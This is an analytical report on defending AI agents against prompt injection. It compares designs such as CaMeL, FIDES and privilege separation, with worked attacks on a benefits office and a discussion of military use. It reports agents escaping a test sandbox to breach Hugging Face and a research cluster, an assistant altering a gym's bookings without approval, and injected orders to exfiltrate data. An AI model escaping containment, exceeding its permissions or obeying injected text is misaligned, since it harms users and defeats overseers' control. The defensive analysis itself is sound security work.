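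Smaller models have also improved. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap and fast model, largely matched Anthropic's most capable models against adaptive attackers in programming and computer-use tests. It did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly in tasks where it operated a computer through its screen. Organisations often choose cheap models for high-volume work such as sorting post, so attack success rates for a developer's best model may not apply to the model they use.

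### Whether browser injection is solved

The Decoder reported the result of zero successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article notes that this result requires auto mode, and that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

The result is impressive, since professional testers wrote the attacks, Anthropic had kept the scenarios out of the model's training, and a program checked whether each attack had worked. But even with zero failures in 129 scenarios, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level, if the scenarios were a random sample of everything attackers might try. They are not a random sample, because attackers will look for whatever the testers missed. Each scenario also received only ten attempts, while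 He and colleagues' programs had about 250.

The published figures also leave out a common configuration, the probes without auto mode. Claude Cowork, the product in the test, always uses the probes, but auto mode is optional. Anthropic reported rates for the model with no safeguards and with auto mode, so people who leave auto mode off don't know their risk in a browser.

Independent evidence is limited. Anthropic designed and ran the browser test itself, and when it published the system card it was still setting up the programme that would pay outsiders to attack Opus 5. Zscaler's test on live malicious websites used Zscaler's own agent, so it did not measure Anthropic's safeguards. The closest to an outside check is the Gray Swan benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK and US government AI institutes and several developers. In that test, which was not limited to browsers, attacks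 on the model alone succeeded at a small but measurable rate. These results neither contradict nor confirm the zero success rate in Anthropic's browser test. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that one product, with its strongest safeguards turned on, blocked every attack in one demanding test by its own developer.

That test, like the others, counts only injected instructions that the agent carried out, so none of these success rates covers a false claim about a broken cooker.

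## How permissions can be enforced outside the model

A benefits office has to plan for a successful attack even if its model resists almost every known one. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker could use any tool the agent can use, and to rely mainly on deterministic safeguards that limit the agent's actions.

### Dropping to the author's privileges

He endorses a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. An office wouldn't let a stranger who emails it use the payment system, so a model shouldn't have access to that system while it is reading the stranger's email.

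A model's input usually has several authors. Applied strictly, the rule then gives

permissions = P(user) ∩ P(author 1) ∩ P(author 2) ∩ …

where P(x) is the set of actions that x may take, and ∩ keeps only the actions that appear in every set. A caseworker may open files and approve payments. An applicant may send letters and ask about her own claim. Once the assistant has read her letter, it may do only what both of them may do, so it cannot pay her.

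Narisetty and colleagues connect this approach to Biba's 1977 security model. In that model, a program that reads less trusted data drops to the data's level of trust, and no program can change anything at a level above its own. On their reading, an agent can regain authority for an action only if a trusted party endorses the action.

The rule doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack. But a strict version would make the assistant useless for its main job, because the office wants letters to lead to payments. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) offers a looser version, in which a model that has read untrusted text keeps its tools, but software tracks which sources have influenced it and restricts its later tool calls accordingly. Other designs divide the work between two models, so that the one choosing the actions never reads the letter.

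### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, Google and ETH Zurich, 2025) proposed CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a caseworker asks the assistant to pay for an applicant's cooker at the price in the shop's quote.

1. A planning model receives the caseworker's request and a description of the available tools, but not the quote. It writes a short program:

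```
quote = read_enclosure(case)
price = reader("What is the price in pounds?", quote)
pay(case, price)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. At the second line, it gives the quote to a separate "quarantined" model that has no tools. The interpreter stores this reading model's answer as `price`, and the planning model never sees it.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything computed from a value inherits its label, so `price` is marked as coming from the quote.
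4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values and their labels against a security policy. The office could reject any price over £250 that came from an outside document, or any account number that didn't come from its own records.

An order hidden in the quote may manipulate the reading model, but that model can only return a wrong price. It cannot add a step to the program, such as emailing the case file to a stranger. This property is called control-flow integrity. An attacker may still influence which of the planned steps run. For example, if the program pays for cheap cookers and refers expensive ones to a caseworker, a false price can change which of these it does. The security policy limits the damage from false values, and can also stop the program from sending private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

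CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in areas such as banking, email and travel. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used almost three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

That threat model excludes attacks that only produce misleading text, such as a false summary for the user to read. The developers also demonstrated two ways information can leak despite the labels, one of which involves an error the attacker triggers.

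Microsoft researchers developed a related design, FIDES (Salem, Tople and colleagues, 2025). It labels data for both integrity (whether it is trusted) and confidentiality (who may see it), and can hide selected information from the planning model. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that FIDES's confidentiality guarantee does not cover leaks through a program's choice of steps. For example, if a program sends a harmless message only when a private file mentions a certain illness, anyone who receives the message learns that the file mentions it, even though the message itself contains nothing private.

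### Letting only restricted data through

CaMeL's planning model has to write its program before either model has read the letter. It can prepare for several possibilities, but it can't change the plan in response to something unexpected. Type-directed privilege separation, which Jacob and colleagues used in their shopping agent, is more flexible because the reading model can pass back numbers, true-or-false values and fixed choices.

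They also built an agent that fixes software bugs and a calendar agent that arranges meetings by email. The calendar agent's reading model turns each reply into a list of proposed times, chosen from a fixed set of slots, and its planning model compares these with the user's calendar. Without this protection, injected emails made the agent reveal private calendar entries in 63% of exchanges.

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, protected | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, protected |
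|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

How much this restriction limits an agent depends on how much of the useful information fits into the permitted types. A list of times contains nearly everything a calendar agent needs. But much of the useful information in a bug report is in the written description, and the reading model could pass on little more than the type of bug and where in the code to look. Even finding a workable set of fields for the bug report agent took considerable testing.

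Each agent faced only one pre-written attack, so the zeros alone would be weak evidence. The stronger argument for the method is that an attacker's sentences cannot reach the planning model. A long enough list of numbers could in principle encode a sentence, however, so Jacob and colleagues also limit list length.

### Design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six ways to build an agent with this in mind:

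| Pattern | How it limits the agent | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Get the model to pick the wrong action, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the details of a planned action, such as the wording of an email |
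| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Change the answer for that document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and another reads, and the planner handles the reader's answers without seeing them | Corrupt those answers |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's words before the model writes its reply | Influence the steps that come before the removal |

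A fixed plan is weak protection if the planned tools are powerful. Suppose an agent commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could still get it to find confidential files and move them to a public folder.

Map-reduce limits the attacker more tightly. If an agent has to collect a month's invoices, a separate copy of the model can read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file could cause the model to count it as an invoice, but the attacker could have done the same by sending a fake invoice.

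Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable security guarantees. Their design patterns make agents more secure by restricting them so that they can no longer do arbitrary tasks.

### Redesigning the benefits office

Suppose the benefits office rebuilds its assistant along these lines. The office pays for household items if the applicant's monthly income is below £1,200, and for each kind of item at most once a year.

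A caseworker attaches each letter to a case, and the software starts a separate run that can act only on that case. A reading model without tools then fills in a form, using separate copies of itself for the letter and each enclosure. The form has five fields:

- the item: cooker, fridge, bed or other
- the reason: broken, stolen, never had one or other
- the price, from £0 to £500
- the applicant's monthly income, from £0 to £5,000
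- whether the letter raises anything else (yes or no)

Ordinary code checks the form against the office's rules and its record of past payments. It pays up to £250 for a cooker or a fridge and up to £200 for a bed, and only into the bank account already on file. Everything else goes to a caseworker, including any request marked "other" and any change of bank details. Routine post doesn't need a planning model, because the steps are always the same. The office could add one for caseworkers' less predictable requests.

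| Attempt | Result after the redesign |
|---|---|
| The letter contains forged working notes that dismiss an earlier payment | Fails, because ordinary code looks up the payment and the form has no field for exceptions |
| The letter orders the assistant to send the case file to a stranger | Fails, because the model that reads the order has no tools |
| A letter about one case orders a payment on another | Fails, because the run can act on only one case |
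| A thief sends new bank details in the applicant's name | No automatic payment goes to the thief, but a caseworker could still believe the letter |
| Hidden text makes the reading model report too high a price | Succeeds up to the limit for the item |
| The applicant falsely claims that her cooker has broken | Succeeds |
| Someone logs in with a caseworker's password and records an exception | Succeeds, because the software treats the request as the caseworker's |

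The most the office can now lose to manipulated letters without a caseworker's involvement is £700 per case per year, if the applicant gets all three items at the maximum price. Before, each payment was limited to £500, but the assistant could request any number of payments. The form also has about 80 million possible combinations of answers, few enough for a computer to test the payment rules on every one for a given case, whereas testing every possible letter would be impossible.

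In exchange, the assistant loses much of its flexibility. One applicant may write that a flood has ruined her kitchen and ask what the office can replace first. Another may ask the office to pay the shop directly because his bank account is overdrawn. The old assistant could have suggested a solution, but the new one can only pass their letters to a caseworker.

### Why a false income figure still works

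Suppose an applicant earns £1,500 a month but writes in her letter that she earns £1,100. The reading model enters £1,100 on the form, the software labels the figure as coming from her letter, and the rules treat it as below the £1,200 limit. Each step works correctly, but the office pays £180 that it should not have paid.

She could also enclose a genuine payslip for £1,500 with hidden text telling the model to enter £1,100. This injection gains her no more than the lie did, and it is easier to discover later because anyone who looks at the payslip will see the real figure.

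*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) finds that CaMeL fully enforces the integrity of instructions and data flows, but the paper treats "judgment integrity" as a separate property. CaMeL can keep a false figure out of the plan, but that doesn't correct the figure.

Because the label shows that the figure came from the applicant, the office could set a stricter rule and require a figure from the tax authority's records instead. Her lie would then fail if the records were accurate. However, the office would also turn away someone who lost his job last week and whose records still show his old salary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that authenticating a source establishes where information came from, not whether it is correct.

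### Human approval

An office can require a person to approve payments that software can't safely approve on its own. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL and similar designs also ask a person for approval when untrusted text has to lead to an important action. Approval works best when the reviewer can see exactly what will happen. A reviewer can check an email's recipient and wording fairly easily on a computer screen, but much less easily through a voice assistant. Few people can judge a technical command, and an attacker may choose one that looks harmless. An email can also contain stolen information in characters that don't appear on the screen.

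Reviewers also get tired. If an official reviews 200 payments a day and one in 10,000 results from manipulation, he will see such a payment about once every 50 working days. After weeks of legitimate requests, he may approve the manipulated one without reading it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers can approve unsafe actions, and that frequent requests for approval remove much of the benefit of automation.

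Review can also fail if the reviewer relies on a summary written by the agent. Suppose forged notes have convinced the old assistant that an earlier payment doesn't count. It may write in its summary that the applicant is eligible, and the official will then approve the payment for the same false reason. This defeats the purpose of separation of privilege, because one deception is enough to mislead both the assistant and the official.

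The office can avoid this by having ordinary code build the approval screen. The code should take the amount, the bank account and past payments directly from the office's records, and the screen should show them with the source of each value and the original letter. The official would then see the earlier payment, although he still couldn't tell from his desk whether the cooker works.

Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* reports that tracking information with labels can also reduce the need for human intervention. An agent might ask for approval only when untrusted text affects an important action. That would help less at the benefits office, where almost every payment depends on a letter, so the office would also need limits on routine payments.

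### How these designs performed in 2026

Much of the early evidence for these designs came from tests with fixed attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models with adaptive attacks. A language model rewrote each injection over six rounds, guided only by how often earlier versions had worked. A filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adaptive attacks got through. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models.

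Rewording an injection is little help against CaMeL, because its protection doesn't depend on recognising suspicious text. It does depend on correct policies.

Ma and colleagues also found that vague requests are riskier. Some of their tasks specified everything, such as changing an address to a given one. Others left out a detail, such as the amount of a bill. A third kind let outside text determine the action, as in a request to do everything on an online to-do list. "Go through the post" is also a request of this kind. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time on the third kind, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on the other two.

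Estimates of how much CaMeL limits an agent's usefulness and speed vary widely. In a small test in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but the agent completed only 27.5% of tasks with CaMeL. With PromptArmor, which screens text before the agent processes it, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of tasks. An office might reasonably prefer PromptArmor for work where a successful attack would do little harm. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters, partly because the planning model has to write a program.

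Stronger models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL's restrictions. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, on a benchmark of professional tasks that several agents complete together. They had to add descriptions of each tool's output format because the planning model writes its program before it receives any output.

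Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes for the task. On a small open model, it reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. The researchers then wrote an injection designed to make the rule-writing model loosen its rules, which succeeded 2.6% of the time. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the protected agent made about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers work for a company that builds such security tools, and they acknowledge that the adaptive attack may have been weak.

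### When agents pass work to each other

CaMeL protects a single agent, and its guarantee can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. A user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie. One agent fetched the records, a coordinating agent had them summarised, and a third sent the message.

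The records contained an injected order to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents treated the order as untrusted data and kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions. The messaging agent's planning model read the order and added the email to its plan.

The researchers' solution sends instructions and data in separate fields, and keeps the labels when data moves between agents. In their tests on five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and never when the agents also used separate fields. The tests provide little evidence about the strongest models, because the attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without a defence. The researchers ran CaMeL without security policies,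 so they measured only the benefit of separating instructions from data.

If the benefits office used an outside agent to summarise medical letters, its software should likewise pass the summaries on as untrusted data.

### Use in products

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, so developers can now use some of these ideas without building them from scratch. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), every piece of content gets integrity and confidentiality labels, which the software carries through tool calls automatically.

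Microsoft has also described prototypes for MCP and for GitHub Copilot CLI, a programming assistant. In one scenario, a stranger posts a public bug report asking for information from a company's private code. An unprotected assistant that reads the report might copy the information into a public comment. However the stranger words the request, a label-based policy can block the comment because it would make private data public.

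The labels are only useful if developers apply them correctly. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the released version of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

### How much of access control these designs restore

CaMeL's interpreter fills much of the role of Anderson's reference monitor. It checks every tool call, and an attacker cannot get an exception by writing persuasive text. But it can only check actions that pass through it.

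An incident in July 2026 showed how hard it is to restrict every route an agent could use. OpenAI was running agents in isolated test environments, with some of the models' own safeguards turned off. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the agents could not connect to the internet directly, but they used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate with one another and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outsider had directed them. The system lacked complete mediation because the package service could make requests on the agents' behalf that the restrictions should have blocked.

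Labels partly restore what Lampson's system got from adding the sender's name to each message. They work well while ordinary code keeps values separate. But once a model combines several documents, the software cannot tell which documents influenced each part of the answer, so it has to give the whole answer the labels of all of them. After a few rounds, almost everything may count as both private and untrusted, and a strict policy would block most useful actions. The labels can also be wrong from the start. If a caseworker pastes part of an applicant's letter into her request, the software will label the applicant's words as hers.

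Least privilege is hardest to restore for agents with varied tasks, because someone has to decide what each task requires. The benefits office can write its rules by hand because it knows in advance that it will pay for cookers, fridges and beds, but someone who wants a personal assistant to handle whatever comes up can't list its tasks beforehand. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that using a language model to write the policy makes the protection unpredictable again, since nobody has a formal specification to check the policy against.

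## What this means for sensitive roles

If an organisation can't write a complete policy in advance, it has to leave some decisions to the model and accept that an attacker will sometimes influence them. A benefits office can probably tolerate an occasional wrong payment, but a bank that releases large transfers or an army that chooses targets may be unable to accept even one error.

### What makes a role sensitive

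Four features of a role determine how much damage a manipulated agent could do in it:

- *Harm*: how bad the worst single action would be.
- *Reversibility*: whether anyone can undo that action, and whether they would discover the problem in time.
- *Exposure*: how much of the text the agent reads comes from people who would gain by manipulating it.
- *Abuse from above*: whether the people entitled to give the agent orders might misuse it.

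An action can cause no direct loss and still be irreversible. Deleting a log file, for example, may permanently hide a large theft. A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber-security agency, describes a small real case at a gym. A user's AI assistant changed the gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it.

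Security advice most easily overlooks abuse by the people in charge. Suppose a minister wants the benefits office to stop paying everyone who has complained about him. If a hundred clerks have to carry out the order, some will probably refuse or tell a journalist. An AI agent might do it after a single instruction. Defences against prompt injection don't reduce this risk, because they make the agent better at obeying the minister. The model might refuse, but his staff could give it a false reason for the order or switch to a more compliant model.

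### Freestone's case against natural language as a command language

Armies have long known that a badly worded order can get people killed. Freestone (2026) applies that experience to language models in *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*. The Australian Army's research centre published the paper, but the paper's views are not necessarily official policy.

Freestone defines a command as a way of controlling someone's behaviour without direct force. He compares languages by how complex their commands can be, how ambiguous they are, and how much context the receiver needs. A programming language allows very complex commands, but each symbol has one meaning, and the programmer has to spell out everything the computer needs. Natural language evolved among people who were partly allies and partly rivals, so people use it to deceive as well as to communicate honestly. Its ambiguity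 often helps the speaker, who can reuse a small set of common words or tell two listeners different things with one sentence.

In one example, a user tells an agent to book a flight to Melbourne next Wednesday at around 7. The airline's website requires an exact date and time, so the agent has to decide which Wednesday the user means and how close to 7 is close enough. An order can also depend on unstated assumptions. A commander may not mention that he wants to avoid casualties, because officers who share his training take it for granted.

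From the 1960s, many programmers hoped that people would one day program computers in plain English. Freestone says this failed mainly because of ambiguity and missing context. He accepts that language models now let people command a machine in ordinary words, but he doesn't accept that it is wise to do so just because it is possible.

Militaries compensate by making their own language more rigid. Freestone cites the charge of the Light Brigade and the Battle of Gettysburg as disasters that followed from vague orders. Soldiers now use phonetic alphabets, call signs and a standard vocabulary, and many give orders under five fixed headings: situation, mission, execution, administration and logistics, and command and signal. In a *readback*, the receiver repeats the message, which catches misheard words. In a *back brief*, he explains in his own words what he thinks the commander wants, which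 catches an order he heard correctly but misunderstood.

Organisations can apply the same methods to agents by accepting requests only in a fixed format or by having the agent explain its task before it starts (a back brief). Both reduce speed and flexibility, which are the main reasons for using a language model. Freestone also notes that a back brief doesn't ensure that the agent will do what it has described.

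These methods are much better at preventing misunderstanding than manipulation. An officer may give an agent a correctly formatted order to summarise the day's intelligence reports, and the agent may give an accurate back brief. But if one of the reports contains an injected instruction, the agent will read it only after giving the back brief.

Freestone would let the army use language models to summarise and translate documents, search internal databases and do office work. He would also let an agent sort information by importance, since at worst someone would miss something important or waste time on something trivial. But he would not let agents issue orders, connect directly to command systems, communicate with other agents or operate a soldier's computer, and he would require a person to approve any output that may lead to action outside the system. The Australian Defence Force uses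 five levels of consequence in risk assessments, and he treats the top three, from "moderate" upwards, as too serious for these systems. He also thinks it would be a mistake to settle for agents that are only as reliable as human communication.

Freestone's central claim is that the models will improve but natural language will not. This is convincing about ambiguity, since no amount of intelligence can recover an intention that neither the order nor its context reveals. But a better model can notice that an order is unclear and ask. Ambiguity alone also can't justify the ban, because human officers receive orders in natural language too. Freestone also overstates the contrast with programming languages. He writes that they keep instructions and data absolutely distinct, but SQL injection exists because programs often fail to do so.

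The case for treating agents differently from officers therefore depends more on Freestone's second argument, about trust. People are more honest and careful because they feel guilt, want to keep their reputation and fear punishment. Nobody can court-martial an agent, so he concludes that it cannot hold a place in the chain of command. This argument is strong for abuse and carelessness but weaker for deception, because the threat of punishment doesn't help an honest officer recognise a good forgery.

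### Military decision support

The stakes of summarising depend on what the reader does with the summary, though Freestone counts it as a low-stakes task. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that US policy has neglected this. The Pentagon's main directive on lethal autonomy, 3000.09, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank a commander's options. These systems have received little scrutiny because a human makes the final decision. The US military already uses them in operations, most recently in Iran, and some rely on commercial models. Anthropic's Claude is reportedly part of one such system, Palantir's Maven.

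In the memo's example, a system combines intercepted messages, satellite images and local people's social media posts about unusual military movement. It gives analysts a ranked list of targets, with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only forces already nearby, and the system offers a munition with a larger blast radius. The commander and a military lawyer then decide whether to accept the greater risk to civilians.

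People make every decision in this example, but the system determines which targets they consider and in what order. It also reads text that an enemy can write. Someone who wanted a particular building hit could post false reports of vehicles arriving there, which might move the building up the list without any injected instruction.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect people to catch fewer such errors than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. Operators under time pressure tend to trust a system's output, especially if it fits what they already expected. They may gradually leave the reasoning to the system and lose the skill needed to check it. The technical failures the memo lists come from experiments, and it documents no strike that went wrong because someone manipulated a model.

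The memo recommends that the Pentagon name one accountable person for each engagement, require careful human review of every target at every stage, carry out legal reviews of the systems, and keep readable records of the model's reasoning. Those records would help investigators, but they are a poor basis for approving a strike. In Anthropic's tests, a monitor missed most of an agent's dangerous actions when it read the agent's reasoning along with the actions. An analyst needs the intercepted messages and images themselves, and enough time to look at them.

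### Official guidance on agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (May 2026). The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests asking whether a repetitive task is worth doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than automating it.

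The six agencies want a person to approve any agent action that could do serious harm or would be hard to reverse. The organisation, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A person should review any request to delete audit logs before it is carried out. Organisations should start with small, clearly defined tasks and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

In one of the guidance's scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted account performed every action.

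The guidance recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes. This needs care because, if the agents run on the same model, text that manipulates one may well manipulate the others.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, sees the clearest benefits in tasks that are repetitive, well understood and low-risk. The magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC published interim advice on 20 August 2026, ahead of formal guidance, after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had approved. According to Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, the advice is that an organisation should first decide how much autonomy an agent needs, from only making suggestions to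 acting alone, and strengthen its controls to match. It should not rely on the safety features built into the model.

Formal standards are less developed. David C links his advice to a baseline security standard for AI from ETSI, a European standards body, and the joint guidance refers readers to NIST's general frameworks. But the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the standards relevant to agents as immature. They recommend classifying each action by its likely impact, its probability and whether it can be reversed, but leave organisations to decide how much risk to accept.

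### The case for using agents anyway

False letters also deceive human officials, so blaming the assistant for every wrong payment is unfair. The important measure is how much more often it makes mistakes than a clerk would. The office could find out by mixing the same test letters into the post each of them handles.

The trend also favours agents. In tests under the same conditions, injections succeeded much less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8, while there is no reason to think that clerks are becoming harder to fool. A ban based on the models of 2024 would now exclude much more resistant ones.

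In *Trust but Verify*, Perry (2026), a US Air Force officer, proposes that the military treat language models as "junior lieutenants" who are capable but flawed and need constant evaluation. They would support a commander's judgement without replacing it. A model could summarise orders from headquarters, draft the annexes of a plan, simulate an enemy's response, or challenge an assumption that junior officers are reluctant to question in front of a general. Speed matters too, because commanders often prefer a fairly good plan now to a perfect one too late, but Perry adds that making a decision instantly does not remove its flaws.

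The study was accepted for publication in May 2025, so its scores for individual models are out of date, but its argument doesn't depend on them. The comparison with lieutenants is weaker. A commander who has watched a lieutenant for a year knows roughly how he will behave next week, but a model may still fail after a year of good performance if an enemy finds the right wording.

Refusing to automate can also leave an organisation less safe. Dave Chismon of the NCSC, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, calls it an "inconvenient truth" that attackers can use agents more freely than defenders, who risk breaking the systems they protect. Automated attacks may therefore improve faster than automated defence. The NCSC's answer is to rank defensive actions by risk and automate the safest first, which often means having the agent advise a person. Chismon says researchers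 still have to find ways to prove that supposedly low-risk actions are low-risk.

### Expected losses at the benefits office

Suppose the office receives 200,000 letters a year and 200 of them are attempts to manipulate its assistant. The software allows at most one payment per letter, with a limit of £500. The expected loss is then

hostile letters × success rate × loss per success

The 0.2% success rate matches the rate for a single attempt on Opus 5 in the Gray Swan test. The 2% rate represents better-prepared attackers or a less resistant model. The last row is a deliberately pessimistic case where ten times as many people try and one in five succeeds.

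| Hostile letters | Success rate | Expected successes | Expected loss | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2% | 0.4 | £200 | 33% |
| 200 | 2% | 4 | £2,000 | 98% |
| 2,000 | 20% | 400 | £200,000 | Almost 100% |

The final column assumes that the attempts are independent, which they wouldn't be if they all used the same text.

For comparison, if a caseworker needs six minutes per letter, the post takes 20,000 hours a year, which costs £400,000 at £20 an hour. The assistant also costs money, and caseworkers would still handle the difficult letters. But in the first two rows, manipulation hardly affects the decision, so the office could reasonably use the assistant, and applicants would get their cookers sooner.

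### Why the same rates are too high for irreversible acts

The payment limit does not protect against other kinds of harm. Suppose the assistant could also give out applicants' addresses, and the 200 hostile letters came from violent former partners. The office can write off £200, but it could not undo the disclosure of an address to one of them. At a success rate of 0.2%, there would be a 33% chance each year that at least one of them got an address, and a 98% chance over ten years.

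To keep the chance of any disclosure below one in a thousand per year, the office would need an attack success rate of about one in 200,000 or less. To demonstrate that with 95% confidence, testers would have to run about 600,000 representative attacks without a success, compared with the 1,130 in the Gray Swan benchmark.

A military system may face fewer attempts at manipulation, but each success could kill many people, and the attacker may be a state that can spend months on one message. An average success rate is weak evidence of that attacker's chances.

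Benchmark rates may also be wrong for the benefits office. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that many tests of agents are sensitive to small changes in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real use. Agents may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test. The real rate could be lower, because most people who write to the office are not professional attackers. But if one hostile letter works and its author posts it online, the office could get thousands of copies within a week.

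Ordinary lies, which these rates leave out, need a separate estimate based on the office's experience of fraud.

### What officials and agents can do to verify an order

No achievable success rate makes a model safe to trust with irreversible acts, so the organisation has to check the order itself. A human official can do this in several ways, and software around an agent can reproduce some of them.

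| Question | Human official | Agent and its software |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent this? | Recognises a face or voice, or calls back | Ordinary code checks a digital signature |
| May the sender order it? | Knows the sender's job, or looks it up | Ordinary code checks a table of permissions, usually more reliably than a person |
| Does the sender mean this exact action? | Reads the order back | Ordinary code holds the action until the sender confirms it on another device |
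| Are the stated facts true? | Visits, phones a third party, or notices something odd | The agent can consult only the records and people that its tools reach |
| Is it lawful? | Asks a lawyer, refuses, or reports it | The model may refuse or refer the order to a person, but wording can influence its judgement |
| Who answers for a mistake? | The official | A person whom the organisation has to name |

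Agents do best on the first three questions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend requiring cryptographic signatures on commands. The sender's device combines the message with a secret key to produce a signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check. If an attacker changes one character of the message, the check fails. A copied command still has a valid signature, so each command also needs a unique number and an expiry time to prevent reuse.

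Two mistakes would defeat this protection. The first is to rely on the model to act on the result of the signature check. If the software only adds the words "signature valid" to the model's input, an applicant can write the same words in a letter, so the software should block unsigned orders itself. The second is to sign a vague order. If a caseworker signs "deal with this case", the model still decides almost everything, whereas a signed order to pay £180 to the account on file for a numbered case leaves it no choice. A signature can protect only what the order specifies, so Freestone's fixed formats help with security as well as clarity.

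Confirming a request through a second channel forces an attacker to compromise two systems at once. If a letter asks the office to change an applicant's bank details, the software can send a confirmation message to the phone number already on file. It shouldn't use a number from the letter, which the attacker could have supplied. It also shouldn't let the model write the message, because a manipulated model could ask the applicant to confirm something harmless instead.

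### What a valid signature cannot prove

A signature shows that someone with a particular key approved a particular text. If the key is safe, the signature identifies the sender, and a table of permissions can then show whether the sender may give such an order. Neither check shows that the order is lawful or that the claims behind it are true.

In one of the joint guidance's scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security update on every computer and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, destroying the evidence in the logs. The insider was outside the privileged IT group, so a check of his authority would have stopped him. If a member of that group had made the same request, it would have passed every check on identity and authority. The rule that a person must review any deletion of logs would still have helped.

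A separate problem is that a genuine order can rest on false information. A commander may sign an order to strike a building because a decision-support system has ranked it as an arms depot. If the enemy planted the reports behind that ranking, the strike hits the wrong building even though the signature is genuine and the commander has the authority and is acting in good faith.

Many countries' military law requires soldiers to refuse plainly unlawful orders, and developers can train models to do the same. That is worth doing, but an enemy can then stop a legitimate operation by convincing an agent that a lawful order is unlawful. An organisation gets firmer protection against superiors who abuse their authority by requiring a second person, whom the superior doesn't control, to approve the order, and by keeping logs that neither of them can edit.

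### Which roles suit an agent

An organisation should start by assuming that every hostile attempt works, because it can then decide most cases without knowing the success rate. At the benefits office, 200 successful letters would cost at most £100,000. If the office could afford that and recover from it, the assistant can act within limits that ordinary code enforces. The measured success rate then affects only the budget.

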